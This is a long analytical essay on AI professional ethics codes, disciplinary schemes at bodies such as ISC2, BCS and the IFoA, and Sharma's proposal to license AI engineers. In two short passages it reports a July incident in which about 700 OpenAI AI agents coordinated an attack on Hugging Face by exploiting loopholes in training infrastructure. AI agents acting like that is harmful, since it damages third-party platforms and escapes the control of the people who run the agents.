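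Members do have enforceable duties under an older document, the ISC2 Code of Ethics, whose four short canons they must follow as a condition of certification. ISC2's *NEW! Code of Professional Conduct* explains that the new code does not replace the Code of Ethics. A complaint to ISC2 must identify the canon that the member has violated, and the member can lose certification as a result. The committee that handles these complaints has a remit to advise on enforcing the Code of Ethics, and ISC2's description of that remit does not mention the new code.

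The new code might still affect disciplinary cases indirectly. If a certified manager hid a serious weakness in an AI system from the customers who relied on it, a complainant could allege a breach of one of the canons and cite the new code's warning against "concealing risks" as evidence of what the profession expects. Panels use the actuaries' guidance in much the same way. ISC2 has not said whether its panels would use the new code like this. An uncertified practitioner would have no certification to lose.

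### The missing middle tier

Most of these codes have principles but little in the second tier. The table compares the four bodies. Its column on mandatory standards includes only specific conduct requirements for AI work, such as the surveyors' rule on recording whether an AI output is reliable.

| Body | Binding principles | Mandatory standards for AI work | Guidance | Who can face discipline |
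|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 25 principles | None in the code | Explanations under the principles; case studies | Members, including those of special interest groups |
| IEEE | Ten clauses | None in the code | None in the code | Members |
| BCS | 21 duties | None in the code; CITP assesses competence | Courses, including one on building AI ethically | Members |
| ISC2 | Four canons | None; the 2026 code is more detailed but has no enforcement mechanism | Practice guides, case studies and a course | Certified members and associates, under the canons |

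ISC2 comes closest to having three layers of text, with short canons, a longer code and detailed guides, but its middle layer is not mandatory. One of the guides advises against "departing from best practices without a justified, documented reason". This closely resembles the comply-or-explain rule for actuaries and surveyors, but security professionals are not required to follow the guide.

The explanations in ACM's code are harder to classify. In a draft of the current code, ACM (2017) described them as guidelines that help members understand and apply the principles. They are more specific than the principles, and a panel would presumably read the two together. But they still explain broad duties and do not prescribe a test, record or deadline that a panel could check without first interpreting the principle.

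IEEE publishes detailed standards on AI, including IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. These are technical standards, so an IEEE member does not commit misconduct by working on a project that ignores them. Similarly, BCS's course on building AI ethically, which supports alignment with the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, may improve a developer's work without adding to their obligations.

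An older code for software engineers went further than any of the four. In the 1990s, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote a joint code with a short version stating its aspirations and a full version with detailed clauses. IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* warns that without the aspirations "the details can become legalistic and tedious". Under one clause, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The code leaves engineers to decide which tests are appropriate. A middle tier could develop this kind of duty for AI by specifying which tests are appropriate for which systems.

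The pattern extends beyond Britain and America. South Africa's Institute of Information Technology Professionals (IITPSA) adapted its code from an international one based on ACM's. IITPSA (2021) calls the code "prescriptive" and warns that members could face sanctions for breaching it, while its separate Code of Good Practice is not prescriptive. The institute therefore has a binding top tier and an advisory bottom tier, with nothing mandatory between them. ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics*, which covers information-systems auditors and related occupations, also states that non-compliance can lead to an investigation and disciplinary measures. Enforceable principles are therefore fairly common in computing, but enforceable detail is much rarer.

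There are some sensible reasons for this. A computing society has members who write games, run databases, design chips and train language models, and a requirement that suits one group may be useless to another. RICS had an easier task with its AI standard, because surveyors mostly provide similar services. AI developers can also resign from a voluntary body that imposes a burdensome requirement on them, and still keep their jobs.

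Some useful requirements would not depend on a particular technique. A professional body could require a member who approves a model for release to record what dangerous abilities the team tested for, what it did not test, and why release was still reasonable. A panel could check whether that record existed. The main problem would be identifying the member responsible, because dozens of people may contribute to a release and the person who approves it may be an executive who belongs to no professional body.

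### A safety concern under the four codes

A hypothetical case illustrates the lack of detail. An engineer discovers that colleagues cut a safety test short so the company could release a model on schedule. Her manager tells her that the remaining risk is acceptable and reminds her that the test results are confidential.

As an ACM member, she should report the risk. If the company's leaders do nothing, she may need to "blow the whistle", but ACM cautions that misguided reporting can do harm and that she should assess the situation carefully first. IEEE's wording is stricter. She has agreed to disclose dangers promptly, and the clause has no exception for confidential information. It does not specify whom she should tell, and IEEE will not take the report itself.

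The BCS code would put her in a more awkward position. She must have due regard for public health and the wellbeing of others, but she must also not disclose confidential information without permission from the "relevant authority", here her employer, unless legislation requires it. She can press the matter inside the company without breaching confidentiality. Before going outside it, she has to decide whether the law requires or protects the disclosure, which she cannot determine from the code.

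ISC2's code would have her communicate the risk clearly, escalate her concern through her organisation's own reporting channels and document the decision. It also says professionals should always follow their organisation's code of conduct, which could be a problem if her company's rules permit what worries her.

All four codes support her in raising the concern internally, and she could use any of them to persuade a reluctant manager. They differ on the harder question of what she should do if he refuses. A mandatory standard could specify how serious a risk must be before she has to report it, to whom, and how long the company has to respond. Even then, the professional body could discipline her, but it would have no power over the company that released the model, or over the manager unless he was also a member.

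### Experiments on codes and oaths

A code could improve conduct even if nobody enforces it, by reminding people of their duties or teaching them something new. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for a decision. Instructing some participants to consider the ACM code had no observed effect on their answers compared with a control group.

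This is good evidence that a professional society can't change decisions simply by showing people its code, but it is weaker evidence about small effects. If researchers split 168 people evenly into two groups and ask a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 15 percentage points. A code that changed the answers of one person in twenty could be well worth having, but an experiment of this size might not detect that effect on any single question.

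The result also does not show that developers ignore ethics, because both groups may already have held the values in the code. This is quite likely for principles such as honesty and avoiding harm, and reading the code would then add little. A specific requirement might have a larger effect, because people cannot guess that they must keep a particular record or notify a particular person. The experiment tested the kind of principles that computing societies have, so it gives little indication of how a middle tier would perform.

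Vignettes leave out most of what makes these decisions difficult at work. Participants do not risk a promotion or disappoint a manager by giving the ethical answer, they will never meet the people affected, and no professional body can expel them for a bad answer. People often describe themselves as more principled than they are under pressure, so good answers to vignettes would not have shown that the code worked either. But a code may be most useful to an employee who already knows the right answer and needs something to cite when refusing an instruction, and a questionnaire cannot measure that benefit.

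Taking an oath requires a commitment that reading a code does not. Jacquemet and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, invited laboratory participants to sign an oath to tell the truth, then gave them opportunities to earn money by lying. The oath roughly halved the number of lies when the experimenters explicitly called false statements lies, but had a weaker effect when they used neutral language. Participants under oath also took longer to decide.

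The contrast with the ACM experiment suggests that a personal promise about one clearly defined act may influence people more than general principles do, but the two studies differ too much to establish this. The promise study measured choices with real money at stake shortly after the promise, while the ACM experiment measured opinions about imaginary situations. An engineer who signs an oath on joining a company might also not face the relevant decision until five years later, when the effect could have faded.

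Since April 2015, employees across the Dutch banking industry have had to swear or affirm that they will act with integrity and weigh the interests of customers and society. The oath came with a code of conduct and a disciplinary system that can fine bankers or temporarily bar them from the industry, whereas AI engineers who sign the BCS code are not subject to any comparable system.

This combination also makes the oath's own effect hard to measure. If Dutch bankers behaved better after 2015, the cause might be the oath, the threat of discipline or the many other rules that European governments imposed after the financial crisis. Researchers can remind randomly chosen bankers of the oath and compare their advice to customers with that of colleagues who received no reminder. But this would measure only the effect of the reminder, because both groups have sworn the oath and face the same disciplinary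 system. It could show no difference even if the system as a whole had improved conduct.

For AI developers, a more informative study would follow real decisions over months or years. It could count how often engineers record failed tests, raise concerns or delay a release, and compare teams before and after a professional body introduced an enforceable requirement. Such a study could be possible at ISC2 if its members vote for enforcement, because certified professionals would then risk a penalty under the new code while uncertified colleagues in similar jobs would not. People who seek certification may be more careful to begin with, but researchers could reduce that problem by measuring both groups' conduct before enforcement began.

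## How professional bodies discipline members and firms

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) publishes both its disciplinary procedure and yearly figures on its cases, so readers can follow a complaint from start to finish and see how few end in expulsion. Members approved the present scheme in December 2022, and it took effect in August 2023, according to the IFoA's *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025*. The steps described here come from the draft rules in the *Disciplinary Scheme of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries*. The glossary of the IFoA's *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025* describes the same sequence of panels.

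### A complaint against an actuary

Anyone can complain about an actuary, and the IFoA's own executives can also start a case. The head of disciplinary investigations assesses each complaint but cannot reject one without the agreement of a panel of two, an actuary and a lay person (someone from outside the profession). They can reject a complaint if the alleged conduct would not be misconduct even if proven, if there is no reasonable prospect of proving it, or if another body or a court should look at it first. The complainant can ask a new panel to review the decision.

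Once the IFoA accepts a complaint, a case manager investigates it, sometimes with the help of an experienced actuary. The member must cooperate, and a refusal can itself become a complaint. If the public needs protection before the facts are decided, a panel can suspend the member or restrict their practice for up to six months at a time. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) can also take over a case.

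Some cases end by agreement at this point. The case manager proposes an order that records misconduct and sets a penalty, such as a reprimand or a fine. If the member accepts it, another panel of two must approve it. Otherwise the case manager writes a report, and an adjudication panel meets in private to decide whether there is a case to answer. This panel has at least three people, one of them lay. It can dismiss the case, send it to a tribunal, or invite the member to accept a finding of misconduct and a penalty. If the member refuses or ignores the invitation, the case goes to the tribunal.

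Tribunal hearings are usually public. The panel has at least three members, including an actuary and a lay person, and an independent lawyer advises it. The IFoA must prove its case to the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which means showing that misconduct is more likely than not. This is much easier to meet than the criminal standard. The panel first decides what happened and then whether it was serious enough to be misconduct. If a criminal court has convicted the member, the panel must accept the court's findings of fact.

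The tribunal can decide against a sanction, or it can impose a reprimand, a fine, retraining, conditions on membership, suspension for up to two years or expulsion for up to five. It can also withdraw a practising certificate, which actuaries need for certain senior roles. For someone in one of those roles, losing the certificate could be as serious as expulsion. After an expulsion ends, the former member must apply to return and show that they are suitable.

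Either side can appeal if an assessor finds that it has an arguable case. The IFoA publishes tribunal and appeal decisions unless a panel directs otherwise, and its online list of determinations names members. The draft rules do not require the IFoA to publish an adjudication panel's decision to dismiss a case.

Three complaints about pension reports for divorcing couples show where the threshold for misconduct lies. One report contained several errors, but the assessment panel decided they could not amount to misconduct, and a second panel agreed. An adjudication panel dismissed another case, about an alleged calculation error and a failure to consider the risk of redundancy. The third actuary received a reprimand and a £2,000 fine for making errors, failing to take responsibility for them and communicating badly with the complainant.

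### Thirteen complaints in a year

The IFoA received 13 complaints in the year to May 2025, down from 23 the year before. Cases often last more than a year, so the rows of the table do not all cover the same complaints.

| Stage | Who decides | Result, year to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | One actuary, one lay person | 8 complaints accepted, 5 rejected |
| Agreed order | One actuary, one lay person | 1 finding of misconduct |
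| Adjudication | At least three people, one or more lay | 9 cases: 5 dismissed, 3 findings of misconduct, 1 sent to a tribunal |
| Tribunal | At least three people, including an actuary and a lay person | 4 cases against two people, misconduct in all |
| Appeal | A separate panel | 2 linked cases: finding varied, penalty unchanged |

The IFoA counts the three adjudication findings as accepted, but its case list shows that one of the three people rejected the proposed penalty and had to go to a tribunal. That leaves five people with a concluded finding of misconduct. Two of them lost their membership or the right to rejoin, one for three years and the other for two, subject to an appeal. Both were students who had sent the IFoA false documents to get exemptions from its exams.

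The fines were small, and legal costs could be much larger. A tribunal reprimanded one member for offensive social media posts, and the member had to pay a £2,000 fine and £13,603.75 in costs.

The IFoA has around 34,000 members, so it received about one complaint for every 2,600 of them. The Institution of Structural Engineers reports that about one in 1,000 of its qualified members faces a complaint each year. Complaints seem to be even rarer in computing, since ACM received five to ten a year when it had about 100,000 members.

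The number of people BCS can discipline may be the more important figure. BCS's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* gives a membership of 69,691 in August 2025, including 13,447 students, and estimates that well over a million people work directly in information technology in the UK. Even if every member worked in IT in the UK, BCS could discipline fewer than 7% of that workforce.

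### Why expulsion deters an auditor more than a developer

The deterrent effect of a sanction depends on how likely it is and how much it would cost. Economists usually multiply the two, following Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment. For expulsion from a professional body, a simple version is

expected loss = *p* × *T* × (*M* − *N*)

where *p* is the chance that someone who commits misconduct is caught and expelled, *T* is the number of years for which the expulsion affects their income, *M* is their annual income as a member and *N* is their annual income afterwards.

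The difference between *M* and *N* depends on whether the law reserves the work for members and, if it does not, whether clients or employers require membership. The figures below are invented. All three people earn £90,000 a year, the effects last five years, and the chance of expulsion is 2%.

| Person | Income after expulsion | Loss over five years | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditor, who must leave audit work | £50,000 | £200,000 | £4,000 |
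| Chartered surveyor, some of whose clients insist on membership | £60,000 | £150,000 | £3,000 |
| Software developer, who keeps the same job | £89,800 | £1,000 | £20 |

Suppose each of them could gain £2,000 by skipping a safety check. If they cared only about money, the threat of expulsion would deter the auditor and the surveyor but not the developer. Even if the computing society caught and expelled every offender, the developer would lose only £1,000, which is less than the gain from skipping the check and a quarter of the auditor's expected loss from a 2% chance of expulsion.

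The surveyor's position is less secure than the auditor's because it depends on clients' habits. If banks and house buyers stopped asking for chartered surveyors, a surveyor's expected loss from discipline would fall towards a developer's, even if RICS's rules stayed the same. A developer's expected loss could also rise, because a public finding of dishonesty might persuade an employer to dismiss the developer, but that decision would be the employer's.

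BCS has promised to take any appropriate action under its code over Horizon, the faulty accounting system that led the Post Office to prosecute more than 700 of its branch managers. But it acknowledged in an article by the regional news site Business Biscuit that even after disciplinary action "we can't stop people from practising, because we don't regulate them".

The chance of being caught is harder to estimate than the consequences. The right figure is the share of offenders who are caught, not the share of all members who face a complaint, because most members have done nothing wrong. Nobody knows how many offenders there are. If one actuary in 100 committed misconduct each year, there would be 340 offenders, and five findings would imply a chance of about 1.5%. If there were 34, the chance would be nearly 15%. The chance of expulsion would be lower in both cases, because most findings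 lead to a milder penalty.

### Registering, inspecting and fining firms

A complaints system can deal only with misconduct that somebody notices and reports. Bodies that regulate firms can look for it themselves by making inspection a condition of registration. They can also punish the firm if its deadlines or staff cuts contributed to the misconduct, not just the employee who signed the work.

RICS (2024) can impose three levels of penalty on firms and individuals: fixed penalties, compliance orders from its head of regulation, and sanctions that only a tribunal member or panel can impose. According to RICS's *Disciplinary and regulatory decisions*, a disciplinary panel can caution, fine, impose conditions, expel an individual or remove a firm from the register. RICS's *Sanctions Policy* (2023) applies a form of comply or explain to panels, which may depart from the recommended approach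 to penalties if they record the reason.

Britain regulates audit more strictly, because only firms registered with a recognised supervisory body, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, may audit company accounts. Only a "responsible individual", a qualified auditor authorised to take charge of audits, may sign a firm's audit reports. The regulator can therefore question a named person, while the firm remains accountable for how it supervises and resources the work. The Financial Reporting Council inspects a sample of the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers, and the supervisory bodies inspect other audits. Inspectors choose which files to read, so they can find poor work that no client has complained about.

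Inspection needs a penalty for firms that obstruct it. The Association of International Accountants' *2026 Disciplinary Outcomes* (2026) records two such cases in June. One accountant failed to cooperate with a review of his practice, did not send in required documents and did not complete the renewal of his practising certificate. The association gave him a severe reprimand and fined him £1,500. Another accountant also failed to cooperate, and the association immediately suspended his practising certificate. It did not have to show that either man's client work was bad to impose these penalties.

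Fines on large audit firms are much higher. In October 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction and services company that had collapsed in January 2018. The fine would have been £30 million without a discount for cooperation and admissions. The FRC also fined the partner who led the audits £350,000 and excluded him from the accountancy profession for ten years.

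The fine was about 0.7% of the annual revenue of KPMG's British business, which was then nearly £3 billion. The partner's penalty was probably much heavier relative to his means. Removing a large firm's registration would be a far greater threat than a fine, but four firms audit nearly all of Britain's largest companies, and closing one would leave many clients looking for an auditor at once. A regulator that supervises very few firms may therefore hesitate to use its strongest sanction, and the firms presumably know this.

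The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) has two schemes for firms, and the second gives it much more power over them. The first, its Quality Assurance Scheme, is a voluntary accreditation for employers, with 42 organisations in nine countries. An employer that leaves loses its accreditation but can carry on its business. The second scheme licenses actuarial firms to give certain kinds of financial advice, under the supervision of the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the IFoA's *Professional standards*, only 11 firms hold this licence, but without it they would need another form of authorisation to continue that work.

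### Accredited registers and liability caps

Governments can strengthen a voluntary code without reserving any work for a professional body's members. Britain vouches for a register, and Australia gives members legal protection.

The Professional Standards Authority oversees the statutory regulators of British health professions, including the regulator of doctors. Since the Health and Social Care Act 2012 it has also accredited voluntary registers for health and care occupations that have no statutory regulator, such as counselling. To be accredited, the organisation that keeps a register must set standards for its practitioners, check that they are qualified, handle complaints about them and remove those who are unfit to practise. The authority assesses the organisation, not individual practitioners. Practitioners on an accredited register may display the authority's quality mark.

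Anyone in Britain may work as a counsellor, so someone removed from an accredited register can still see clients. Removal hurts only if clients, employers or insurers look for the mark. In the formula above, accreditation works by widening the gap between *M* and *N*, which happens only if people trust the public authority more than they would trust the register alone. Accreditation also gives the register something to lose, because the authority can withdraw it if the register handles complaints badly.

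Australia's professional standards schemes reward members of approved associations more directly, by limiting the damages they must pay if a client sues them, for example for negligent advice. An association applies to the Professional Standards Councils, which can approve a scheme for up to five years. In return, the association must monitor its members' conduct, manage the risks in their work, and run a complaints and disciplinary system. Members must hold insurance or assets that can meet claims up to the cap, and must tell clients that their liability is limited. The legislation sets a minimum cap of A$500,000, and many schemes set higher ones. No cap applies to claims for death or personal injury, or to losses from fraud or dishonesty.

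If an accountant's negligence costs a client A$10 million and the accountant's liability is capped at A$2 million, the accountant or the insurer pays A$2 million and the client bears the other A$8 million. If the chance of such a claim is one in 1,000 each year, the cap saves the accountant and the insurer an average of A$8,000 a year between them, and lower premiums can pass some of the insurer's saving on to the accountant. A member who leaves the association loses that protection for future work, so expulsion is expensive even in an occupation that people can practise without being members.

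The clients with the largest losses bear the cost. Supporters of the schemes reply that compulsory insurance makes claimants more likely to receive something, and that better supervision should prevent some losses. Clients as a group benefit only if these gains exceed the damages they give up. The caps do not cover deaths and injuries, so they would not apply to many of the worst accidents that an AI system might cause.

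### Whether professional bodies protect their members

All of these arrangements rely on the professional body to enforce its own rules, and critics have long complained that such bodies protect their members. In Britain the best-known criticism came from the Shipman Inquiry, which examined how a family doctor had been able to murder more than 200 patients. In 2004 its chair, Dame Janet Smith, concluded that the General Medical Council had looked after doctors' interests too much and failed in its main purpose of protecting patients. At the time, doctors elected by other doctors held more seats on the council than any other group. Half the council's members are now lay people, and since 2012 a separate tribunal service has heard cases against doctors.

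Other professions still draw similar complaints. *No action taken against Post Office barrister who broke the rules*, on the website Post Office Scandal, reports that a barrister faced no action for work at the Court of Appeal that he was "not authorised" to do. The decision depended on a September 2025 court ruling about a term whose exact meaning lawyers still debated, so leniency may have been reasonable, and one case cannot establish a pattern.

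A body might also punish what embarrasses the profession more readily than bad work. Of the five people with concluded findings at the IFoA in the year to May 2025, one had a criminal conviction, one had written offensive posts, and two had falsified documents to avoid exams. Only the actuary who wrote the faulty divorce report had failed a client. An outsider can recognise an offensive post much more easily than a poor assumption in a pension valuation, and the IFoA can act only on what it learns about, so these cases do not prove bias. They suggest, however, that the complaints system reveals little about the quality of most actuarial work.

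Professional bodies accused of protecting their own usually point to lay members and outside supervision. Half of the IFoA's regulatory board, including its chair, are lay people, and the board works independently of the IFoA's governing council. RICS's *Constitution of Regulatory Tribunal Rules* (2020) barred members of its governing council and its standards board from sitting on the tribunal, so that the people who wrote the rules did not also judge breaches of them. However, the IFoA's rules guarantee only one lay seat on an adjudication or tribunal panel of three, and panels decide by simple majority, so two actuaries could outvote the lay member.

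The evidence that these safeguards work is encouraging but mostly comes from the bodies themselves. In the *Annual Report of the Disciplinary Committee*, Simpson and Heath (2025) report that an IFoA sub-committee reviewed every panel decision in the year and found the written reasons consistently high in quality. A committee member who read ten closed files also had a very positive impression. The FRC, an outside body, reviewed the disciplinary function in 2024 and made no formal recommendations. Simpson and Heath also note that there are too few cases to establish trends, which makes it hard to detect favouritism or rule it out.

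Some actuaries evidently do follow their duty to report colleagues. Fellow actuaries made 17 of the 23 complaints against members in the year to May 2024 and four of the 13 in the following year, which is some evidence that actuaries don't simply protect one another.

Outside supervision of the IFoA is also limited because the FRC carries it out under a voluntary memorandum of understanding. In May 2022 the government confirmed that it would legislate to put a statutory body in charge of overseeing the IFoA, but it dropped the plan in late 2025 and the voluntary arrangement continues. The IFoA had lobbied against the legislation, arguing that it might raise costs for members and their employers and make the profession less competitive. Peter Tompkins, a member of the IFoA group that worked on the issue, said the law would also have had unintended consequences for the public interest. He called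 the result "an excellent example of how we have advocated" for members.

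## The case for licensing AI engineers

Computing societies cannot stop an expelled developer from working, but a law could, by reserving AI development for licensed engineers. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has argued in detail for such a law. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) presents the idea to general readers, and *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) expands it into a law review article.

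### Sharma's argument

Sharma claims that AI causes harm mainly because of decisions engineers make while building it. Some engineers lack the skill to build safe systems. Others have the skill, but employers racing to release products press them to cut corners. A licence would exclude unqualified people and give qualified engineers shared standards, a personal duty to the public, and a ground for refusing instructions that break the standards. Courts could then judge an engineer's work against those standards in a malpractice case, meaning a negligence claim against a professional.

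Under Sharma's scheme, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. A licensing board would set the qualifications, write mandatory codes and technical guidelines, and hear complaints. It could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licences. It would also decide what counts as "AI engineering", including whether people who compile training data or test models need a licence. In 2023 Sharma left open whether the states or the federal government should pass the law, but she now prefers a federal board because AI products cross state lines. Academic research and open-source work would stay outside the scheme, just as a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

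David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham. The security expert Bruce Schneier was doubtful. He wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of licensing software engineers but that "it never seemed feasible".

### What BCS asked for in September 2026

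BCS has made a similar comparison with medicine but asked for less. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, pointed out at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September that doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers all have qualifications, codes and oversight (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). She also referred to an incident in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

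Logan wanted clear standards, ethical training, independent scrutiny and "regulation where it is needed". She emphasised AI assurance, which means checking whether a system is safe and performs as its supplier claims. BCS leads a government consortium that is trying to make assurance a profession. Logan drew a comparison with doctors, who must be licensed, but in O'Sullivan's account she did not ask for a compulsory licence or for a law reserving any AI work for BCS members.

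She supported the call with a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. That is good evidence of demand among people who have already joined a professional body. But BCS would gain from that demand, and the survey gives little evidence about engineers who are not members.

### Whether harm begins with engineers

Sharma's best example of harm from poor engineering comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict the course of their illness, and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. One review of 62 of these models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma attributes the failure to bad data, weak methods and bias. A competent engineer could have recognised many of these errors, and a licensing exam could test for that competence.

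Sharma's other cases fit the premise less well. American courts have used a system called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend. A high score meant a high chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, but among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely to have received a higher score. Researchers showed that no design could remove both kinds of disparity. Sharma calls the choice an ethical decision that engineers now make. But training in statistics does not give an engineer the authority to decide which unfairness a court should tolerate. A professional standard could require the engineer to explain the trade-off to the court, which would then have to choose.

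As O'Sullivan describes the July incident, the agents exploited loopholes in OpenAI's own training infrastructure, so the danger arose inside the company and not from a product it had sold. A licence for commercial products might not cover the people who ran those agents. Sharma's exemption for research makes sense for a university laboratory with a small model, but at a company that trains the most capable models, a research experiment could be more dangerous than most products. Her exemption for open-source work needs similar care, because she also suggests that the profession might forbid the open release of highly capable models, which it could not do without authority over open-source developers.

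### Pressure from employers and the power to refuse

Sharma has reasonable evidence that competition makes companies less cautious. Several large companies had held back AI systems because they were concerned about false answers and other risks, then released them after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Companies have also cut their trust, safety and ethics teams. Employees who raise ethical problems take personal risks, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds.

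Facial recognition shows why Sharma wants a rule for everyone. Google built a system that could identify strangers by their faces and decided it was too dangerous to release. Clearview AI, a much smaller company, later sold one anyway. Google's restraint did not protect the public, whereas a licensing law could have covered both companies. However, by Sharma's account, Clearview's founder had no real AI engineering talent and worked from published research and free code. Nobody was pressing him to ignore his professional judgement. A licensing law would have stopped him only if the authorities had noticed what he was building and enforced the law.

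For engineers who have an employer, Sharma compares the licence to a doctor's. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make the care negligent. The doctor can refuse, and the hospital cannot bring in an unlicensed replacement. The duty that doctors share matters at least as much as the individual one, because any other doctor who took over and complied would also risk losing their licence.

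Even so, a company can look for somebody who will agree. Suppose an AI company needs one licensed engineer to approve a risky release and employs five who could do it. If each would refuse with a probability of 90%, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would approve is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 such engineers it rises to 88%. The profession could make this harder by requiring the company to show each engineer it asks to sign any earlier refusals and the reasons for them. The engineers' decisions would then no longer be independent, and one who signed after four colleagues had refused would struggle to plead ignorance before a disciplinary panel.

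Licensed engineers still face pressure from employers and clients. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, a blog post from a training company, lists improper use of the seal, the stamp with which an engineer certifies a document, among the most frequent violations in the state. Engineers sealed documents they had neither prepared nor directly supervised, sometimes because of such pressure. A training company is a weak source for how often this happens, but some licensed engineers plausibly do give way. Whistleblower protection laws can make refusal less risky for engineers, with or without a licence.

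Sharma also assumes that engineers would set stricter standards than their employers want. She believes many engineers want to do good, although she acknowledges that the field has "libertarian undertones". If most licensed engineers thought that slowing AI down would do more harm than releasing it early, they could write permissive standards. An engineer who objected to a release would then have no professional rule to cite.

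### What malpractice law would add

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may find that a whole industry's usual practice is careless. In a malpractice case, the court generally defers to the profession's customary practice, which experts explain to the jury. Sharma argues that until AI engineers need a licence, courts will not judge them by customary practice. An ACM task force had reached a similar view about software engineers. Its chairs explained in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that American courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against them because their profession was not licensed.

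Sharma thinks the customary standard would help both engineers and the people injured by their systems. Engineers who followed accepted practice would have a defence even if the system later failed, which matters because some errors are unavoidable. Injured people could sue even if they had no contract with the engineer, and the engineer could not use a contract with the customer to avoid this liability. If the profession's standards required engineers to document their decisions, claimants could more easily prove what had gone wrong. Employers would probably buy insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors, so there would be money to pay successful claims.

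The weakness is that custom may not be careful enough. If engineers throughout the industry test a model for two days before release, an engineer who does the same has followed the custom, even if two days is far too short. The problem is worse for the most capable models because only a few companies build them, so their employees' habits largely determine what is customary. A written standard that required more than current practice would help, but then drafting the standard would matter more than the change in liability.

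The task force worried that engineers would lose control of their own standards. Insurers might offer lower premiums for practices that had done well in court, which would give engineers a financial reason to follow them even where they thought another method was safer. Sharma's history of American medicine gives this some support. Doctors let state legislatures write practice guidelines into statutes. The guidelines could then become outdated, and patients could not challenge them as substandard. She wants federal legislators to refuse similar requests from AI engineers.

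A claimant would still have to show that a particular engineer's decision caused the harm. That is much easier when a diagnostic tool misses one patient's cancer than when a chatbot slightly misleads millions of people.

### The failed licence for software engineers

Texas tried to license software engineers long before anyone proposed to license AI engineers. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* defines an "engineer" as a person whom the state has licensed to practise engineering. In June 1998 the state's engineering board added software engineering to the specialities it licensed. By May 2002, Texas had 44 licensed software engineers. Texas then let people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, qualify without the usual exams.

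ACM opposed licensing. Its governing council resolved in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. The council also worried that the public would take a licence as a promise of dependable software, which nobody yet knew how to guarantee. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the council thought it had become too involved in licensing. In 2001 the task force considered only safety-critical software, where the case for a licence should be strongest, and unanimously concluded that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective.

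Some of the task force's reasons concerned the exams of the time. Candidates for an American engineering licence first had to pass an eight-hour exam on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers studied. The examiners had also moved to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to subjective marking, and the task force doubted that they could test whether someone could build safe software.

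The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas board continued without ACM. They formed a consortium to develop a specialised software exam, and ten licensing boards wrote in support of it, C+S Engineer reported. Texas had closed its experience-only route to a licence in 2006, so software engineers had to take an exam in another discipline until the new one arrived, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

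The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets the American licensing exams, first offered the software engineering exam in 2013. The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in total, and 19 people registered for the next one in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in total over two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to discontinue the exam after April 2019. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers, software engineering had 15 first-time candidates in 2017, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering and 317 in chemical engineering.

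The numbers were probably low mainly because software engineers did not need the licence. Nearly all states exempted people who worked for a company, as the task force had noted, and companies employ most people who write safety-critical software. Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, said in NSPE's report that it is hard to get people to take an exam if licensing boards do not regulate the field. Civil engineering supports this explanation. State agencies must approve the designs of roads and many buildings, and a licensed engineer has to authorise those designs. In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers had a licence, compared with 10% of electrical engineers.

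The exam's failure is strong evidence against a licence that engineers can work without, but poor evidence about a compulsory one, because doctors would also sit fewer exams if hospitals could employ them without a licence. The exam had 81 candidates in five years, too few to show whether those who passed built safer software. Its history does show that a state can add a speciality to its licensing scheme without affecting most of the people who do the work. Sharma's proposal depends on legislators requiring the licence for work inside companies, which engineering law has usually exempted.

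### What an exam could test

A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and the task force found none for safety-critical software. Critics make the same objection to licences for AI engineers. Sharma replies that standards in every profession start out crude and improve, and that AI already has some. For example, engineers should understand enough statistics to choose a suitable model and know how to look for bias in a dataset. They can also "red-team" a system, or deliberately try to make it misbehave. She thinks a profession would force the field to develop further standards sooner.

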